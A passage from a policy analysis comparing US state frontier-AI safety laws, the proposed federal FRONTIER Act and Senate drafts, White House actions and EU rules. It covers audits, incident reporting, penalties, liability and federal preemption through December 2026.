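| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report with each new model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
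| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Can victims sue under it? | No | No | No |

Victims can still sue for negligence in all three states, and a developer's published plan may help them because it records what the company thought a careful developer should do.

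The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out. The definition covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or other serious crime without supervision. The attack in the $2 billion case fits none of these, because the criminals directed the model for weeks. Read literally, the laws would let a developer write a safety plan that ignored such attacks. SB 1047 was better on this point because it covered a model that gave people precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

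### What a yearly audit adds

Suppose the developer in the $2 billion case had promised in its published plan to compare each account's requests over several weeks, then quietly let the system lapse. In California, officials would probably find out only from a whistleblower or after an attack. SB 315 requires an outside auditor to check every year whether the company is following its plan. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

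But the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own plan. A developer that promised very little would pass if it kept those promises, even if it never monitored accounts. No state law yet sets a minimum level of safety for releasing a frontier model or requires every developer to have a particular safeguard.

The fines do little to fill this gap. A company that dropped the $200 million safeguard in the earlier examples would save far more than it would pay in a $3 million penalty, unless officials counted many separate violations. Publicity is probably the stronger pressure, because customers, insurers and juries can all read in an audit that a company broke its promises.

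### The FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would have outsiders judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the CLAIM Act, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it releases one, and report a serious incident within 72 hours. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it does. These thresholds would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue test would miss. The fine would be up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A developer that promised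 the $200 million safeguard and skipped it for a year could owe $365 million, so keeping the promise would cost less.

The largest companies, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company's safeguards were adequate and recommend corrections if they were not. The company would have 14 days to say what it had done or would do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough.

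The bill does not plainly make it an offence to ignore the verifier's advice. The department could write rules on when corrections become compulsory. Without such rules, an unsafe company would face bad publicity and, in the worst cases, an emergency order. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model or restrict who may use it. An initial order would normally last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals possible. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

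An order could help prevent misuse by making a developer switch off a dangerous feature for ordinary customers while keeping it for defenders. It could do little about an open-weight model that strangers had already copied, because it binds only the developer and people acting with it.

### Weighing benefits against risk

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Of the provisions in these American texts since SB 1047, this comes closest to a required level of safety, but the standard is lower than it sounds.

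The model in the earlier example brings benefits worth $2 billion a year, far more than the expected harm from misuse with or without the $200 million safeguard. It would therefore pass a test that weighs benefits against expected harm even without the safeguard, although the safeguard prevents more harm than it costs. Under negligence law, the developer would be considered careless for leaving it out.

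If a disaster were five times as likely, the expected harm without the safeguard would exceed the benefits, so the model would pass the test only with the safeguard. The test would therefore stop a model that does more harm than good, but it would let the developer of a very useful model skip precautions that are plainly worthwhile. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs.

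Verifiers would also have to estimate risks that nobody can measure well. Two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one put the yearly chance of a terrorist pandemic at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in a million. The developer could then choose the more lenient one, as with the certifiers in California's original SB 813. To limit this, the bill requires the department to approve each verifier's methods and lets it take away a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out not to be safe enough.

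### Help that anyone could find

The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same figures for deaths and damage as the state laws, but it adds help with a "cyber weapon". The bill does not define that term, but it would probably cover the code in the $2 billion case. Property includes intangible property, so stolen money may count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

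The bill counts a model's help only if it is "not publicly available", and excludes information available "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. This protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook, but it should not protect one whose model gathers scattered facts into a complete plan and corrects the user's mistakes, because no public source offers anything similar.

The exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model, so a model's answers do not become public merely because another model gives the same ones. But the separate phrase about help has no such limit. A developer could argue that hacking assistance was already publicly available if anyone could get it from a free copy of DeepSeek. If regulators accepted this, a frontier company's duties would shrink each time an open-weight model matched its model's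 abilities. That would make some sense, since the company's safeguards would no longer prevent much, but Congress should decide the question openly.

The department may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. This drafting choice is harder to defend, because only Congress could respond if dangerous models came to need less computing.

### Who could sue

The FRONTIER Act neither shields developers from liability nor gives victims a new right to sue them. Only federal and state attorneys general could collect its penalties. The bill would preserve "generally applicable" state law, so the shops and clinics in the $2 billion case could still bring a negligence claim. A state law like the ARCH Act should survive too, because the bill overrides state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but not liability for harm.

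The bill does protect verifiers very broadly. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier had knowingly lied about the developer's account monitoring, it could lose its licence, but the shops would have no claim against it because the only harm was financial.

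The reason to protect auditors from lawsuits is that few firms know how to do the work, and fewer would take it on if missing one weakness could bankrupt them. But an auditor that nobody can sue has less reason to be thorough when its client would rather it wasn't. A cap on damages, or immunity only for honest mistakes, would attract auditors without protecting dishonest ones.

### What would happen to the state laws

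As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The forum commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. It also objects that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, so an employee could report an incident to the government and still lose their job.

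The June draft would have overridden more state law than the July version, but only for three years. The Office of Lori Trahan says the July version's narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. In exchange, the July override has no end date.

It also has no delayed start, so the state duties could end on the day the bill became law. Developers would then have a year to publish their federal safety plans, and the largest would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, backs the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements are ready, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Congress could do that by adding one sentence, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

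Trahan has since moved further towards the states, releasing a summary of a rewrite on 19 November that includes floor preemption. More protective state laws would survive, and federal law would override weaker ones. According to Politico's reporting, summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

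Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than a federal 72-hour deadline. A federal fine of $1 million a day would exceed New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation only from the fourth day. If courts had to compare whole laws rather than single clauses, developers might not know for years which rules applied. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so how she would settle this is unknown.

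### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that could be stricter. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and no text was public when the report appeared on 14 September.

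Nobody can yet say whether a federal duty of care that overrides some state law would help the victims of an attack. It could remove the biggest doubt in a misuse suit, which is whether a developer owes strangers any duty, but only if courts let victims rely on it. If Congress let only an agency enforce the duty, and the override of state law extended to negligence claims, victims could end up with less legal recourse than they have now.

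The power to block a release is the strongest tool in these proposals and the most likely to slow innovation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may release a model unless the Secretary finds an imminent risk. If the Senate bill instead made companies wait for approval, a slow agency could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

### What the White House can do without Congress

President Trump has favored what he calls self-policing by frontier developers and has sought to discourage states from regulating them. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband grant.

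An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier AI for SB 53 to conflict with. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement in July 2026 that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, but the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this.

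The pressure can work anyway. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. This is only partial evidence of the order's power, since Colorado's legislators had doubts about the act long before the order. Utah is a clearer example. In February, the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill, which had passed a House committee with no votes against. The bill then died in the state Senate.

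The White House's March 2026 framework only makes recommendations to Congress, and the accord of 29 September is voluntary, so neither is legally binding. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump, and it deals largely with internal and external auditors who would assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

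The accord and SB 315 therefore have similar terms on paper, but they differ when a company stops cooperating. Illinois could fine a company that dismissed its auditor, while under the accord the president could only complain. The Federal Trade Commission already pursues companies for false claims, so it might accuse a signatory of deceiving the public if the company had advertised audits that never took place, but openly leaving the accord would not be deceptive.

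### A patchwork or a set of laboratories

Obernolte argues that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said at a debate on 1 December that differing requirements would burden smaller businesses most, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, answered that states are "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

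The three frontier laws give little support to the complaint about a patchwork. A company can write one safety plan for all three, report every serious incident within 72 hours, and hire one auditor. The laws still differ in their forms, fees and agencies, but these differences matter little to a company with over $500 million of revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, each state would also accept compliance with a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent, though Illinois would require audits at least as rigorous as its own. Schruers's own example was a real conflict between laws that require websites to check users' ages and laws that restrict collecting the data needed to do so, but that conflict is unrelated to catastrophic misuse.

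The three laws are also too similar to show which approach works best. The only substantial experiment is the Illinois audit, which does not begin until 2028. A federal law that displaced SB 315 next year would end that experiment before it produced a result, although national audits would soon provide a larger experiment.

The better argument for federal rules is that a catastrophe can cross state borders. If a model developed in California helps someone release a virus in Ohio, Ohioans bear the harm but had no vote on California's safety rules. Californian legislators may also go easy on an industry that pays taxes and employs people there. Fiefia opposes a federal law that stops states from responding to new dangers, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," but he accepts that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

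A federal floor would address most of his concern and some of Schruers's. It would give every American the same minimum, and companies would face extra rules only where a state chose to go further. The industry's worry that many states would do so is reasonable, but so far the three states that have acted have mostly copied each other.

### The European comparison

Frontier developers that sell in Europe already face heavier duties there. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue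 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million.

The duty to reduce risks goes beyond disclosure, but the Act does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code has them set their own criteria for acceptable risk and bars them from releasing a model that does not meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. For the signatories, a similar American duty would require little new work, which weakens the objection about cost.

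Europe has been less ambitious about lawsuits. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims in negligence cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of a careless developer must therefore rely on each country's negligence law.

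The revised Product Liability Directive is still in place and will apply strict liability to new software from 9 December 2026. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and in difficult technical cases can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. A court would still have to decide whether a model counts as defective when someone gets past its filters.

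The directive would do very little for the victims in the $2 billion case, because only individuals can claim under it, and they can't claim for damage to property they use solely for business. The shops, clinics and banks would have to rely on national negligence law. People who fell ill after a biological attack could claim under the directive, so European law would help most in the kind of catastrophe where developers' safeguards matter most.

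### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities from January at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than bioweapons, since the question covered data centres as well as AI, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

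Democrats cannot pass a law with these majorities alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house, which would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A frontier AI law in the next two years therefore requires either the president's consent or many Republicans voting against him. Trump might accept a bill that overrides state laws, but many Democrats now oppose overriding them.

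Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, would oppose any bill that stopped states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and wants the current Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act. That act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so as written it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in one of OpenAI's tests.

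By 4 December Congress had passed neither Lieu's bill nor the FRONTIER Act. Both lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. New York's law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January. More states may follow, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah, where it died in the Senate he will now join.
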